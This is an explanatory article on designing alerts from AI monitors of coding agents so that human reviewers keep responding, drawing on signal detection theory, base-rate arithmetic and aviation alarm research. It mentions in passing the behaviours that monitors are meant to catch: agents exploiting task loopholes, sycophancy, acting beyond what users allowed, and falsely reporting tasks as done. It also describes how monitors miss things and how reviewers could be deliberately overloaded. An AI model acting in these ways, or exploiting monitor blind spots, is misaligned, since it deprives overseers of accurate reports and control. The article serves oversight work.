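# Designing alerts from AI monitors so that human reviewers keep responding

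## What an alert asks of a reviewer, and why most alerts are false

An AI monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads what another AI system does and flags whatever looks harmful. AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files or sending messages. They leave far more records than any staff could read, so companies use monitors to check them. OpenAI, for example, runs a monitor over its own coding agents. An alert is any signal meant to get a person to look at something, and the reviewer is the person who receives a monitor's alert and decides what to do about it.

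Most alerts from AI monitors are false, even when the monitor is good. People who see one false alert after another may start to answer the true ones late, or stop answering them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Pilots and air traffic controllers have had this problem for decades. Their software also raises many unnecessary alerts, and researchers have recorded how they respond.

### From a session to an alert

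Suppose a coding agent spends an hour fixing a bug for a user. The session record holds every file it opened and every command it ran. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor for such records by which part of the record it receives, how often it checks, and how it turns that input into a suspicion score. Each score is the average of several readings, on a scale from 1 to 10. When a score reaches a threshold, the session goes to audit. The operator can move the threshold, and should consider how many false alarms the human reviewers have time for when setting it.

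A reviewer who receives an alert has to stop other work, open the record, work out what the agent was doing and whether anyone had authorised it, and decide whether to stop it. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) lists three ways a person can respond to an alarm when other information is available: act on it directly, ignore it, or check it first. Reviewers of AI sessions can nearly always check, because they have the record, but checking takes time from other work, and so does the interruption itself. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a lag after each interruption while people gather their thoughts and resume the earlier task. A false alert causes this delay even when it takes only a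 minute to dismiss.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe decisions of this kind. Psychologists developed it to study perception, using experiments in which a person listens for a faint tone in noise and answers yes or no. A monitor's decision has four possible outcomes. An alert is a hit if the session is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless. If the monitor does not alert, the outcome is a miss for a harmful session and a correct rejection for a harmless one.

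Two separate properties of the monitor, its sensitivity and its threshold, determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity is how well the monitor's scores separate harmful sessions from harmless ones. If a monitor is sensitive, the score distributions of the two groups barely overlap. A low threshold catches nearly all harmful sessions but also flags many harmless ones. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a more sensitive monitor.

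Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that a missed conflict between two aircraft can end in a collision, whereas a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an unneeded instruction to a pilot. Air traffic systems therefore alert on fairly weak evidence, and their designers accept the many false alarms that result.

AI monitors show the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half benign. Models with a lower miss rate (the share of misbehaviour they failed to flag) tended to have a higher false-alarm rate (the share of benign samples they flagged). The correlation between the two rates was moderate, at −0.54, and some models beat others on both.

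They also tried to train a better monitor. After training on examples of sycophancy, in which a model bends its answer to please the user, one small model missed few cases of almost any kind of misbehaviour, but its false-alarm rate rose to between 64% and 93%. In effect, the training had lowered its threshold for raising an alert. Training on insecure code did improve sensitivity to insecure code, with misses falling from 59% to zero and only 3% false alarms. But the same model missed 86% of the coding cases in which an AI had exploited a loophole in its task. In this experiment, the improvement did not carry over to kinds of harm outside the training set.

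### Why rare harms make most alerts false

What a reviewer experiences is neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate. It is the share of alerts that prove true, the predictive value, which Manzey and colleagues define as hits divided by hits plus false alarms. That share depends on the base rate, meaning how often the hazard occurs among all the cases the monitor watches. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

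predictive value = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones, or nine a day. If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. Reviewers then receive about 10,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than one in a thousand is true. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, they receive about 109 alerts a day, of which about one in twelve is true.

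| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

If each alert takes five minutes to read (again an invented figure), the alerts in the top row take over 800 hours a day and those in the third row take about nine.

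Improving the hit rate hardly raises the share of alerts that are true. A monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions at a 1% false-alarm rate would lift the predictive value from 0.09% to 0.1%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be true. Cutting the hit rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, the share would fall to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson expected a security officer to stop caring about the alarms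 at that point, though he noted that nobody had run the experiment on security staff and that his evidence came from studies of industrial plants.

The same arithmetic applies outside computing. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that even a sensitive car collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate gives mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare.

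The table can mislead because it holds the hit rate at 90% in every row, and no operator could get from the first row to the third by raising the threshold alone. If the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow bell curves of the same width, as textbooks usually assume, a monitor with 90% hits and 1% false alarms has curves whose centres lie about 3.6 standard deviations apart. Raising its threshold until only 0.01% of harmless sessions trigger an alert would lower the hit rate to about 46%, so the company would catch four or five harmful sessions a day instead of nine. Catching all nine at that false alarm rate would require a much better monitor, with curves centred 5 standard deviations apart.

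Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that judges the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run. Its first stage is fast, and Anthropic instructed it to err towards blocking. That stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real everyday actions and missed 6.6% of a set of overeager ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% of 10,000 actions, but misses rose to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below that.

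At those rates, the two-stage system would raise about 4,000 false alarms and eight true ones on the invented day. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's classifier judges single actions rather than whole sessions, and it normally returns its refusals to the agent instead of calling a person. Even so, this low false-alarm rate would leave a reviewer with roughly one true alert in 480.

Published scores for monitors seldom look this bad because benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real use does. In a test set that is half harmful, like the one Yang and colleagues built, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones has a predictive value of 99%. In the invented company, the same monitor's predictive value is 0.09%. Pramod and colleagues avoid one common summary score because it changes with the share of harmful cases. They instead report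 how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless sessions. That is a fair way to compare monitors, but allowing that rate of false alarms in practice would mean up to 100,000 a day in the example.

When the hazard is common, a much smaller share of the alerts a reviewer sees are false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies one such hazard, false success, in which an agent reports a task as done when it is not. A simple detector that sent the most suspicious 10% of benchmark sessions to review caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. About 7% of all the sessions therefore contained a false success, roughly 7,000 times the base rate in the invented company.

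The base rate depends partly on how broadly the dangerous event is defined. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a review of car collision alarms by Zabyshny and Ragland, who advised engineers to define the event as a loss of safe distance instead of a crash, so that more alarms would count as valid. An AI company could likewise set its monitor to flag any unauthorised use of a password, not only theft. More of the alerts would then be true, though each would matter less.

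### False alarms and nuisance alerts

A false alarm is an alert about a hazard that isn't there. For example, a monitor flags an agent for deleting customer data, but the "customers" are made-up entries in a test file. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's own rule but gives the reviewer no new information or needs no action. If the rule is to flag every change to security settings, an alert about a change the reviewer approved ten minutes ago is accurate but wastes their time.

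Better detection prevents false alarms but does little to reduce nuisance alerts, because in those cases the monitor has made no error. It lacks information about what the reviewer already knows. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe alerts that sound while an air traffic controller is already on the radio fixing the problem, concern an aircraft that is someone else's responsibility, or repeat an alert the controller has dealt with. They also count alerts for situations that would have resolved themselves as nuisances, although signal detection theory would class these as false alarms. Figures for "nuisance alerts" in air traffic control may therefore include false alarms.

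### Compliance and reliance

People respond to a monitor's silence as well as to its alerts. Manzey and colleagues use the psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds. For example, a reviewer who is alerted that an agent has sent a private key to an outside server suspends the agent. Reliance means trusting that all is well when no alert sounds, as when the same reviewer doesn't read any other sessions that day.

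In the invented example, reliance on the monitor's silence is nearly always justified. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor stays silent on 989,991 sessions, only one of which is harmful. Compliance is the problem, because acting on every alert would mean suspending about a thousand harmless agents for each harmful one. The rarer the hazard, the more likely it is that a session without an alert is safe and that an alert is false.

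Meyer proposed that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Some experiments support this, but Manzey and colleagues also cite several in which false alarms reduced both. If those are right, a reviewer who sees too many false alarms may come to distrust the monitor's silence as well as its alerts.

### Three alerts from aviation

US air traffic controllers receive Conflict Alerts and Minimum Safe Altitude Warnings (MSAWs). A Conflict Alert activates when the projected paths of two aircraft will soon bring them closer together than the rules allow, and an MSAW activates when an aircraft is, or soon will be, too low for the terrain and buildings beneath it. Both appear on the radar display, and some facilities add a sound. Neither contains an instruction. FAA procedures tell the controller to evaluate a Conflict Alert "without delay" and to analyse an MSAW "immediately",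 but leave the remedy to the controller's judgement. The time available depends on how far ahead the software projects. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, it must project far enough ahead for the controller to notice and read the alert, decide what to do and radio the pilot, for the pilot to reply and act, and for the aircraft to move.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots two levels of alert. The lower level, the traffic advisory, helps them spot a nearby aircraft and get ready. The upper level, the resolution advisory, gives the range of climb or descent rates that will avoid the other aircraft, and it overrides the controller's instructions. According to *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Recommendations for Operators* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas, a resolution advisory usually comes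 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The design assumes that the pilot responds to the first resolution advisory within five seconds.

The four outcomes of signal detection don't account for timing. A correct alert can come too late to be useful, which Allendoerfer and colleagues call "hit but late". They also describe the opposite case, a false alert that comes too early. For example, two aircraft converge on the same point and the software raises an alert, but twelve seconds later one of them makes a turn that its pilot had planned all along. If the system had waited, it would not have raised the alert. A longer look-ahead means fewer late hits but more of these early false alerts. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) also examines cases in which controllers waited after an alert until they knew more, and others in which they acted without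 reference to the alert.

An AI monitor faces the same choice when an agent copies a password file to a temporary folder. The agent may be preparing to back up the file or to send it to a stranger, and by the time the record shows which, the file may already have been sent.

### Four views on design

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to build. One view is that monitors should raise fewer alerts, so that each is likely enough to be true to justify a prompt response. Another is that a missed or late alert does so much more harm than a false one that monitors should keep alerting early, even if most alerts are false. A third is that monitors should grade alerts by urgency, severity or likelihood and interrupt the reviewer only for the top level. A fourth is that machines should act first, by pausing or blocking the agent, and people should review the decision afterwards.

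## The view that monitors should raise fewer alerts

A monitor prevents harm only if someone acts on its alerts. If false alarms make reviewers slow or unwilling to act, a monitor with a low threshold may flag more harmful sessions but stop fewer of them. Allendoerfer and colleagues took this view of air traffic control and urged the FAA to make cutting nuisance alerts a top priority. Much of their evidence came from laboratory experiments in which psychologists exposed people to false alarms.

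### Experiments on the cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz collected a long series of such experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). His volunteers waited for an electric shock while three warnings, A, B and C, marked its approach. They had three minutes in which they could protect themselves. False alarms weakened both their fear of the shock and their efforts to avoid it. Most of those who protected themselves acted as soon as warning A began.

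Breznitz's volunteers were afraid for themselves, unlike a reviewer at a desk. Later experiments replaced the shock with a task. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of all the alarms. The other 10% or so answered either every alarm or none.

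Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, a student who answers 25 at random will answer about six of the true ones and miss the other 19. Because each alarm looks equally likely to be true, the student should answer all of them or none, depending on whether a 25% chance is worth a response. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his dissertation on the same experiment, Bliss (1993) found that an alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

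Suppose the reviewers at the invented company, where ten of the 1,000,000 daily sessions are harmful, behaved like these students. In the table below, the monitor and its assumed bell-curve scores are the same as before, and only the threshold rises.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful sessions flagged a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true | True alerts answered a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
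| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.008 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | about 100 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 0.001% | 2.6 | about 10 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 0.0001% | 1.3 | about 1 | 56% | 0.7 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor flags nine of the ten harmful sessions, but reviewers answer a true alert only about once every four months. At the highest, it flags about one harmful session in eight, and reviewers answer two true alerts every three days. On these assumptions, raising the threshold prevents far more harm, even though the monitor misses far more harmful sessions. But even in the bottom row, more than nine in ten harmful sessions go unanswered, so a higher threshold isn't enough to make this monitor effective. The top three rows are also extrapolations, since Bliss and colleagues tested no alarm that was true less than 25% of the time.

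Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how fast people respond to warnings. Participants tracked a moving target and received bonuses or penalties based on how accurately they tracked it and how quickly they answered warnings. They answered quickly when most warnings were true. When the share of true warnings was middling to low, response times split into a fast group and a slow one, and at the lowest shares most were slow. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest share tested.

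Getty and colleagues also found that these strategies were close to the best possible for the bonuses and penalties on offer. The slow participants were not being careless. Let *p* be the predictive value, *B* the loss that a prompt response prevents when the alert is true, and *C* the cost of dropping everything when it is false. A prompt response pays when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

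At a predictive value of 25%, responding to alerts is worthwhile only if the loss prevented is more than three times the loss from an interruption. The required ratio rises to 11 at 8% and about 1,100 at 0.09%. Preventing the theft of a private key may well be worth 1,100 interruptions to the company, but the reviewer is the one interrupted. If reviewers slow down because it benefits them, telling them to take every alert seriously will probably do little. The company would have to reduce false alarms or change what it rewards.

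Manzey and colleagues found that the cry-wolf effect is much weaker when people can check whether an alarm is true. They ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did a quality-control task with an alarm that was right between 10% and 90% of the time. In the first, participants couldn't check the alarms, and most ignored many of them when half or fewer were true. In the second, they could check each alarm against the underlying data, although this took time away from another task, and the effect was far smaller. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but giving people another task to do at the same time did.

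People who review alerts from AI monitors can usually check an alert against the session record, so they may ignore fewer alerts than the table assumes, at least while they have time to read them. The case for sending these reviewers fewer alerts depends more on their workload than on distrust of the alerts.

### Evidence from cockpit traffic alerts

False alarms may damage reliance on a monitor as well as compliance with its alerts, according to Manzey and colleagues' account of an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007). That would make false alarms more harmful than they look, because a reviewer who stopped trusting the monitor would start reading sessions it had not flagged, and the invented company has nearly a million of those a day.

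*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) is often cited for the cry-wolf effect, though most of its results favour a low alert threshold. Twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying the aircraft. With help from an automated alert, they also watched a traffic display for other aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alert judged about 75% of the 80 aircraft in each run correctly. In the first experiment, the basic on-off version of the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms. In the second, with twelve new pilots, it made four misses and sixteen false alarms.

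The pilots with more false alarms took about a second longer to respond in some conditions, such as when the joystick task was easy, and were never faster. But they were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. Their sensitivity, measured as the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations, was 3.38, against 1.89 in the first group. They also kept the cursor closer to its target, apparently because they trusted the system to alert them to conflicts and spent less time watching the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe suspected that the slower responses gave each conflict more time to become obvious, though they could not fully explain such a large gain.

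Most of the alerts these pilots saw were true, 78% in the first experiment and 72% (42 of 58) in the second. Wickens and Colcombe warned that the small cry-wolf effect they saw could grow where hazards are rare and fewer than half of alerts are true. Their results on the joystick task may not be robust either. In four experiments with a similar display, Colcombe (2006, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*) found that more false alarms made people worse at tracking and at a memory task.

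### The 70% figure

Allendoerfer and colleagues gave 70% reliability as a minimum standard for alerts. Below that, they wrote, professionals would do better overall to ignore the alert and rely on their own judgement. They took the figure from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who got it by combining published experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same work, put the threshold at around 75%.

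An aid can be worse than none because people don't simply ignore a poor one. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on it even when they would do better without it. In Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the experiment ended. Below the 70% line, then, part of the harm comes from people trusting alerts too much, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

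The figure also depends on what "reliability" means. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, it is the share of all the system's judgements that are correct, including those where it rightly raises no alert. Predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. The two measures are close when about half the cases are hazardous, as in those experiments, but differ widely when hazards are rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the invented company's monitor classifies about 99% of sessions correctly, but only 0.09% of its alerts are true. A monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of sessions correctly.

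Allendoerfer and colleagues blurred this distinction when they set the 70% figure beside their estimate that more than 80% of controllers' alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. Even as a threshold for reliability, 70% isn't a sharp cutoff. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic controllers, cites Rein and colleagues (2013) as finding that performance improved with automation that was 67% reliable. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning that poor aids can do harm, but it isn't a suitable minimum for the share of a monitor's alerts that must be true.

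### Ways to raise fewer alerts

Raising the threshold is the simplest method, and the table above shows how much more harm a monitor then misses. Air traffic systems can also reduce alerts by looking less far ahead. A preliminary field study in 2018 suggested that cutting the look-ahead time for Conflict Alerts near airports from 40 seconds to 30 or 35 might reduce nuisance alerts without making flights less safe. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* explains that the agency had no hard data on the question, so it ran an eight-week simulation with working controllers.

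Other methods, such as merging duplicates, reduce the number of alerts without changing the threshold. Allendoerfer and colleagues trace some of the repeat alerts that controllers receive to noise in the radar data. An AI monitor could likewise raise 40 alerts when an agent retries a blocked file transfer 40 times. A single alert with a count would give reviewers the same information. Merging is safe only when the alerts concern the same event. If the agent then tries to send the file to a new address, that attempt needs its own alert.

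Suppression silences alerts that people already know to be useless. Controllers can suppress an alert by hand, and a facility can set up a suppression zone, such as a military training area where alerts stay off while the area is in use. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended that facilities search their records for places where controllers keep suppressing alerts by hand, and test a zone there. In a conversation they transcribed, a pilot asked why a correctly flown approach kept setting off low-altitude alerts. The controller replied that the altitudes in the system were wrong and that he didn't know whether anyone would ever fix them.

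An AI company could use the same approach to suppress alerts about a test folder where agents delete files all day. Some alerts should never be suppressed. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the system to block suppression of alerts about an aircraft transmitting an emergency code, and a company might do the same for alerts about a private key leaving its network.

Suppression can also hide a real hazard. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, recommended smaller suppression areas for the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW), and a suppressed MSAW contributed to the Guam crash of 1997. Allendoerfer and colleagues called the Board's position reasonable, but argued that where nuisance alerts are common, leaving all alerts on may be riskier than suppressing some. People who can't silence an alert officially may do it unofficially. At one facility, investigators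 found that someone had muffled the MSAW speaker with paper and masking tape.

Zones also have to be maintained. Traffic changes with the hour and the season, so a facility would need many zones, and a supervisor who switched on the wrong one would silence alerts that controllers needed. Controllers also have reasons not to suppress alerts by hand. Many alerts end within seconds, so waiting is easier than typing a command. Some controllers fear blame if an error follows. A suppressed alert also may not return when the situation gets worse.

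Allendoerfer and colleagues addressed that last problem by making suppression work like a snooze button. A controller could silence an alert, but it would come back if the situation lasted or became more urgent. In one of their examples, the alert returns if the two aircraft are still in conflict 20 seconds later. In another, a controller silences an alert when the aircraft are 75 seconds from coming too close, and it returns when they are 45 seconds away. If an alert already meets the stricter condition when it first appears, the controller can't silence it.

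They proposed the same principle for zones. Two aircraft landing on parallel runways would raise no alert at 75 seconds, but would raise one at 25 seconds wherever the aircraft were. With AI monitors, for instance, a reviewer could snooze an alert about an agent that has read a password file, and the alert would return if the agent then opened an outside connection.

A snooze gives up much less safety than a higher threshold because the monitor keeps watching the session, but it still depends on someone judging the first alert correctly. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, warns that people who receive many nuisance alerts may suppress one before finding out whether it is real. The second condition therefore has to be strict enough to catch a mistake and early enough to leave time to act.

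### A simulated reviewer who tires

All these methods reduce the number of alerts, but we can't learn from them how many alerts a reviewer can handle. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored that question with a simulation. A software guard assigns a risk score from 0 to 100 to each action that a coding agent proposes. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person for approval, which Turan calls escalation. The test set contained 125 actions and was weighted towards hard cases.

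If the reviewer never made mistakes, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, because Turan set the cost of letting through the worst kind of action at 50 times that of a false alarm. Turan then made the reviewer tire. If *ℓ* is the number of actions the person has already reviewed and *C* is their capacity, the chance that they judge a dangerous action correctly is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

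A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews and one in five from the 65th onwards. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, about half of them reach the reviewer at that lowest level of reliability. If it escalates too few, the guard itself lets dangerous actions through, so the safest setting is between the two.

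| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan used no human data. The formula for how people tire is an assumption, and Turan acknowledges that it leads directly to the finding that more escalation can be less safe. The formula leaves out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and recover after a break. Turan's simulation also suggests that an attacker could deliberately overload a reviewer to get a harmful action approved, and that escalating fewer routine actions makes this harder.

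The simulation also suggests that reviewers may disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The most relaxed reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the most cautious rated 45 safe. If human reviewers differ as much, no single alert threshold will suit them all.

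The escalation rate of about two thirds reflects this test set and should not serve as a target. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, needed a person's approval or should have been blocked, so even a perfect guard would have escalated about that many. The actual guard was so poor at hard cases that sending an action to an exhausted reviewer was often better than letting it run. It escalated 64% of actions, so the person reviewed 80, far more than a capacity of 10 or 25. If a system handled a million sessions a day and only ten were harmful, a guard that escalated two thirds of all sessions would send reviewers more than 600,000 a day.

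## The view that monitors should alert early even if most alerts are false

The argument for a low alert threshold is that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. In air traffic control, a false alarm may take only a few seconds of a controller's attention, while a miss can kill everyone on board a plane. People who hold this view expect most alerts to be false and think it is worth reviewing them to catch the rare true one.

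People who hold this view also want alerts to come early. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2006), a letter to the FAA, describes a business jet that hit a light pole while approaching Houston in poor visibility in 2004. The low-altitude alert, MSAW, worked as designed and the controller responded promptly, but the alert came only 11.5 seconds before impact. This was partly because the FAA had tried to limit nuisance alerts. Pilots who can see the runway often fly lower than pilots relying on instruments, and the software could not treat the two groups differently. To avoid alerts about the first group, the FAA let all aircraft sink lower before MSAW activated.

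In Colorado in 2005, approach controllers' equipment first raised an alert about a cargo plane more than a minute before it crashed. The airport tower controller, who was talking to the pilot, at first got only a silent flashing alert, because the tower's alarm did not sound for aircraft more than five miles away. When the alarm sounded, the controller warned the pilot immediately, but the plane hit the ground within seconds.

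### The cost rule

Suppose a session has probability *p* of being harmful. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the monitor raises an alert, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_FA, because the alert is a waste only if the session is harmless. If it doesn't, the expected loss is *p* × C_miss. An alert is therefore worth raising when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_FA

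Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p* × (C_FA + C_miss) > C_FA, and so

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the monitor should alert only when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it should alert whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The same inequality determined whether participants in Getty and colleagues' study gained by responding promptly, but here it weighs the consequences of errors for the company rather than for the reviewer.

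A ratio of 1,000 isn't extreme. If a reviewer spends five minutes on a false alarm, a miss at that ratio is as bad as losing about 83 hours of work, or two weeks of one person's time. The theft of a private key could easily do more harm than that.

The 0.1% applies to the least suspicious session that still triggers an alert, so the average alert is more likely than that to be true. At the invented company, with the same bell-curve scores as before, a monitor following the rule would flag seven of the ten harmful sessions and about 0.1% of the harmless ones. That is about 1,030 false alarms, so about one alert in 150 would be true. Lowering the threshold to flag nine of the ten, with about 10,000 false alarms, would make sense only if a miss were about 15,000 times as bad as a false alarm. So someone who accepts the rule can still think that a monitor raises too many alerts.

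### Korean Air flight 801

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), gives the crew's errors as the probable cause. The radio beam that guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the captain had to fly a more complicated approach. He was tired and flew it badly, and the other two crew members failed to correct him. The NTSB listed the FAA's decision to suppress the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system at Guam as a contributing cause.

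The FAA had installed the system in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers believed that many of its alerts were false, so the FAA wrote software that suppressed all alerts within 54 miles, leaving only a one-mile ring at the outer edge active. The FAA intended this as a temporary fix. The change took effect in February 1995, and a new version of the software in 1996 kept it. FAA inspectors in 1995 recorded the suppression as an "informational" item that required no action, and the report of the next inspection, in April 1997, did not mention it.

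Investigators later simulated the flight with the original settings and found that MSAW would have flashed and sounded 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB judged this long enough for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower controller to radio the crew, and the crew to climb. A simpler version of the alert was still active on another display, but it appeared only about six seconds before the crash.

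The 64-second alert might still have failed. The approach controller had stopped watching the flight after handing it to the tower, though the sound could have regained his attention. The captain had not reacted to the cockpit's ground-proximity alerts, so he might not have acted on a controller's warning either.

After the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings and had the full system working within 17 days. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have received roughly 16,000 nuisance alarms if MSAW had stayed on from February 1995 until the crash. At a minute each, those alarms would have taken about 270 hours of controllers' time, which is a small amount to give up for even a modest chance of saving 228 people. But this calculation covers only an airport where a crash happened. A fair calculation would also include the nuisance alarms at all the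 airports where MSAW never prevented an accident.

### The NTSB's advice on suppression

The NTSB had warned about suppression areas before the Guam crash. In 1989, a USAir jet struck four cables on its approach to Kansas City, inside an area where the airport suppressed MSAW to reduce false alerts. In 1990, the NTSB recommended that the FAA issue guidance to keep such areas as small as possible. The FAA changed its guidance, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as satisfied in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered to Guam the software that suppressed almost the entire system.

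After the crash, the NTSB asked for stricter limits on controllers, writing in 1998 that they should be able to mute an alert briefly to acknowledge it, but not turn off MSAW permanently for an aircraft that qualified for it. In 2026 the NTSB made a similar case about cockpit collision alerts, which pilots do not receive below certain heights. It objected that a bill would require the FAA only to evaluate whether lowering those heights was feasible.

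### False alarms that do little harm

People who favour early alerts also argue that some false alarms barely weaken trust, such as those whose cause the reviewer can see. Suppose an AI monitor reports that an agent has copied a private key to an outside server, and the reviewer finds that the server belongs to the company's backup provider. The alert was false, but a careful colleague might have raised the same concern. If the monitor had shown only a suspicion score of 8 out of 10, the reviewer could not have told whether the mistake was reasonable or random.

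Another kind of alert confirms a risk that the person has already noticed. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that when controllers responded to an aircraft involved in a Conflict Alert, 67% of the time they did so before the alert. An alert that matches a controller's own judgement gives little reason to distrust the software. Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless thought that such alerts could distract controllers at critical moments and make them trust the system less. Their recordings of controllers' actions can't settle the matter, because they don't show what controllers thought of each alert.

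Understanding a false alarm can also make the next alert easier to dismiss. Controllers told the NTSB that some approaches set off MSAW even when the aircraft was where it should be. They knew why this happened, and the NTSB warned that the experience could lead them to assume other alerts were invalid too. An explanation helps only if it lets the reviewer tell this false alarm from a true one. In the backup example, the alert would have to show the server's address so that the reviewer would notice if the next key went somewhere else.

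### When false alarms weaken later responses

The main objection to the cost rule is that it treats C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, as fixed. If each false alarm makes people a little less likely to answer the next true alert, C_FA should include that added risk as well as the few minutes it takes to dismiss the alarm.

In December 2002, Philippine Airlines flight 110 descended too early towards the hill on Guam that flight 801 had hit. This time MSAW was on. The approach controller's display showed the alert for 75 seconds, with a five-second alarm at the start, but neither she nor the tower controller acted. A cockpit warning prompted the crew to climb, and the aircraft struck power lines but cleared the ground and nearby houses by about 30 feet. The approach controller had heard the alarm and told investigators that MSAW alerts "go off all the time". She also wrongly believed that a second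 alarm would sound if the danger continued, so false alarms may not be the only reason she didn't act.

Lowering a monitor's alert threshold can reduce the share of harmful sessions that reviewers act on, if the extra false alarms make them respond less often. Suppose a monitor with a low threshold flags 95% of harmful sessions, but raises so many false alarms that reviewers act on only 60% of the true alerts. Reviewers then act on 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of the harmful sessions. If a higher threshold flags only 80% of harmful sessions but reviewers act on 90% of the true alerts, they act on 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, of the harmful sessions.

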